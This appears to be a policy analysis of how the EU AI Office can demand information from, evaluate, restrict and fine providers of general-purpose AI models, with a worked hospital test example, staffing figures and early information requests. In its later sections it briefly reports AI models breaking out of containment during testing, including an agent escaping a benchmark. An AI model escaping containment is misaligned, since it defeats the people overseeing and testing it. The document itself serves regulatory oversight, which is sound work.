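If the Commission's AI Office doubts a provider's results, it can demand more documents (Article 91 of the AI Act), test the model itself (Article 92), require changes (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Technical dialogue | Question the provider informally | None |
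| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to check compliance |
| Article 92 | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | Its information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Require safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Article 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

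Suppose the Office suspects the grading error in the hospital example, where the provider reported a success rate of 25% but the true rate was 35%, high enough to require safeguards.

### Dialogue and information requests

The Office would probably start with a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff discuss a provider's methods and ask for improvements. The European Commission's official answer on the changes of August 2026, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". The Office held them throughout the year before it gained enforcement powers, and it uses those powers when dialogue is not enough.

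A dialogue could settle the hospital case within days if the provider rechecked its grading program and found the fault. But the provider decides how much to reveal, and the public does not learn whether the Office was satisfied.

Under Article 91, the Commission can formally demand the documents a provider must keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine the provider, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In the hospital case, the Office could demand the records of every run, which might be enough to correct the score. But if the testers had given the model poor tools, somebody would have to run the test again.

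### When the Commission may evaluate a model

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. The Office may do this to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate a model's systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Office.

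*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) presents insufficient information and an alert from the scientific panel as the two alternative grounds for an evaluation. But the words "in particular" in Article 92(1)(b) suggest that the Office can investigate a systemic risk without an alert. It may still prefer to have one, because a provider that challenged the evaluation would then have to dispute the experts' reasons as well as the Office's.

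The European Commission lists 60 members of the scientific panel, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must include the relevant facts and a justification. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if a third of its members, currently 20, approve.

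An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but does not oblige it to. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, which would be useful if a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations proved as capable as the leading ones.

### What access the Commission can demand

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to a model, and through other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details for evaluations of general-purpose models and proceedings against their providers. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

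Under this regulation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) and for access to the computers that host it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", if that is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

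The UK's AISI has no comparable right. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and AISI could not require the company to do so.

The regulation does not mention helpful-only versions, but it forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". If a provider has a helpful-only version but offers the Commission only the customer version for a capability test, that version's refusals could well count as such a constraint. It is less clear whether a provider without a helpful-only version would have to make one. With access to the weights, the Commission's experts could try to remove the safeguards themselves.

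The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluation. This keeps the questions private and stops the provider from working out what the Commission is worried about. But the Commission's testers would then need their own live monitoring for cyber tests.

Another clause lets the Commission set minimum speeds for the access it receives. This sounds minor, but it could decide whether an evaluation is feasible. To measure a true success rate of 35% to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, testers need about 350 runs:

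1.96² × 0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05² ≈ 350.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that rate, 350 runs would cost about $59,000, which a regulator can afford, but they would take more than seven months on a single copy of the range. Using 20 copies in parallel would cut that to about 11 days, if the provider's system could handle 20 agents at once.

CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, wrote in April that the draft regulation "would benefit from significant improvements". The final version still gives the Commission broad rights of access, but how much access it gets in practice will depend on what counts as "appropriate" to a particular evaluation, which providers may contest.

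### Who would carry out the tests

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which would save time in an urgent case.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically exclude experts who have had such contracts. Providers can object to an appointment, and the Commission may end it if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria.

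Much of the outside expertise comes from a tender worth €9.08 million. According to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, it has six lots:

- CBRN risks;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI;
- software and infrastructure for evaluating models as agents.

Contractors on the first five lots run workshops on risk modelling, develop evaluation tools, write a reference procedure for risk assessment and monitor new developments. Critical infrastructure has no lot of its own, so tests of attacks on power grids or waterworks would presumably belong to the cyber lot.

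The research nonprofit FAR.AI won the CBRN lot and leads a consortium with SecureBio and SaferAI, as *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced in February. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. Over three years, the group will give the AI Office risk scenarios, thresholds and benchmarks, and will test how much frontier models could help attackers. The thresholds could be especially useful because each provider defines its own risk tiers under the Code. With an independent set, the Office could see which companies tolerate more risk than others.

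The consortium has strong expertise in biology, but its membership shows how hard it is to keep a regulator's experts separate from the companies it regulates. If the Commission appointed SecureBio, a member of the consortium, to evaluate an Anthropic model, it would have to take into account SecureBio's existing work on Anthropic's tests. The Commission could appoint another member instead, but that member might not know as much about virology.

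The scientific panel has similar overlaps. Its members include Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which is an embedded evaluator at OpenAI. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The declarations let outsiders spot a conflict, but the Commission still has to keep that member out of the relevant decisions.

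### Required measures and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. The Commission therefore cannot require these measures unless it can carry out a convincing evaluation.

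Before requiring anything, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. In the hospital case, the company might promise to turn on its cyber filters and have an outside team repeat the test. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by offering to change their behaviour. A settlement can reduce a risk much sooner than a fine would, if the promises are specific enough to check.

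The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that appears to show one before a full investigation. If a provider had followed every rule and its model still proved unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

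The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same maximum applies to companies that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model, so a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing a test it expects to fail. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for these failures, but Article 101 contains no such tier. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to decide in advance who will handle requests for information or model access.

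Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, not counting evidence. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file under confidentiality terms. Under Article 101, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

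The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. This gives the Commission enough time to build a careful case, but it is a very long time in AI development. A fine imposed in 2030 for a test run in 2026 might deter other companies, but it would not affect the model, which the provider would probably have replaced by then.

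### The first information requests

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Commission's first requests under these powers to 24 August 2026. Euractiv reported on 26 August that they had gone out that week. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, but that is when the Commission publicly confirmed them.

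Accounts also differ on which companies had to answer which questions. The Commission contacted more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, and Borak (2026) reported that the questions concerned safety, security and training. Euractiv's more detailed account links the figure of 30 to copyright, and says that only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with others. Euractiv's account is more plausible, since far fewer than 30 companies are likely to provide models with systemic risk.

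Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, confirms that companies with such models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv what the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI;
- how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
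- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

These questions are more about the conditions for good testing than the results. The public descriptions include no request for scores on virology tests or cyber ranges. The Office may already have had those scores from Model Reports, and asking about evaluators' access is a sensible way to judge how far to trust the scores.

The AI Office sent more pointed requests in October, after the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at Anthropic. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged the documents insufficient. The scientific panel helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked the companies about every case in which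 a model had broken out of containment, including whether the case had affected the EU and what they had changed since.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Some lawyers say it does not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

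The Act's text offers some support to both sides. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act ignored everything that happens before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an agent escaping from a benchmark hardly fits that definition. The Commission's position is weakest for Anthropic's internal research model and strongest for models that the companies have placed on the market, because incidents involving those models are evidence about products the Act clearly covers.

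If the lawyers are right, the Commission could still evaluate a released model, but it would struggle to punish a company for unsafely testing an unreleased one. Only a court can settle this, and no case has reached court. The Commission's report on the panel's meeting of 23 November describes information requests but no model evaluations, preliminary findings or fines.

That is not surprising after four months. Christoph points out that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Evaluations are different because they are mainly meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, which is most useful to know while people are still using it.

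### Is the AI Office too small?

In July 2026, Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that more than 40 of the Office's over 140 staff worked in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figures may reflect different dates or counting methods. Both are well below the 100 staff that the chairs of the Code had requested for the unit.

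The chairs expected 5 to 15 providers to come under the safety rules. With 15 providers and four specified risks, the Office would have to follow 60 risk assessments, with about 0.6 staff members for each. With five providers, it would have 1.8 for each. The same staff also have to handle incidents, supervise contractors and read updates when models change. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

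Virkkunen replies that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports them. Mätzler notes that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, and a single employee who reports a hidden test could save it months of work.

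This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A regulator does not need enough staff to repeat every test, because providers have a reason to report all their results accurately if they cannot predict which ones it will check. Contractors can build the tests, and the cost of running them is modest. The Commission also enforces these rules centrally, which avoids the differences in resources and approach between 27 national systems that slowed the enforcement of EU data protection law.

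Even with contractors, officials still have to choose which model to test, judge whether the result is sound and defend it against a company with excellent lawyers and far more experts on its own model. The tender also pays for little specialist time. If the Commission divided the €9.08 million evenly between the six lots over three years, each would receive about €500,000 a year, enough for a handful of experts.

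On paper, the Commission can demand more access than any external evaluator has publicly reported receiving, including METR's team inside Anthropic, so the complaint about access is weaker. Martino Lena argues more convincingly that access helps little if providers still define what "safe" means and decide when they have tested enough. The CBRN consortium's thresholds could give the Office its own standard in one field, but in late November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on CBRN and cyber risks.

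With its present staff, the Office could probably run a few thorough evaluations a year if it prepared the tests in advance, but it could not test every leading model before the next one replaced it. It should therefore focus on models whose release depends heavily on a single disputed result, as in the hospital case.

### EU teams inside the companies

Even a well-staffed Office would usually begin an evaluation after a model had reached the market, since it may receive the Model Report only on the day of release. Hungary wants the EU involved earlier. In October 2026 it published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that the team would join the development and testing of the most advanced models, assess their risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development of those it judged too risky.

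Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December. Tanács noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for independent experts in development and testing, but Tanács argued that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

For an evaluation, the Commission can already ask for the same access as a provider's employees, and the experts it appoints could use that access on the company's premises. Hungary would add a permanent presence from an early stage and the power to stop development. Article 93 lets the Commission take a model off the EU market but does not clearly let it halt training at a laboratory in California. The EU would probably need a new law for that, and even then its main leverage over an American company would be access to European customers.

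A permanent team would have seen the test set-ups that failed in the summer of 2026 and might have noticed the open internet connections. But if EU experts had worked beside a company's staff for a year without objecting to a model, the Commission would find it awkward to fine the company afterwards for inadequate testing. Separating these experts from the officials who decide on penalties would reduce this problem but require still more staff.
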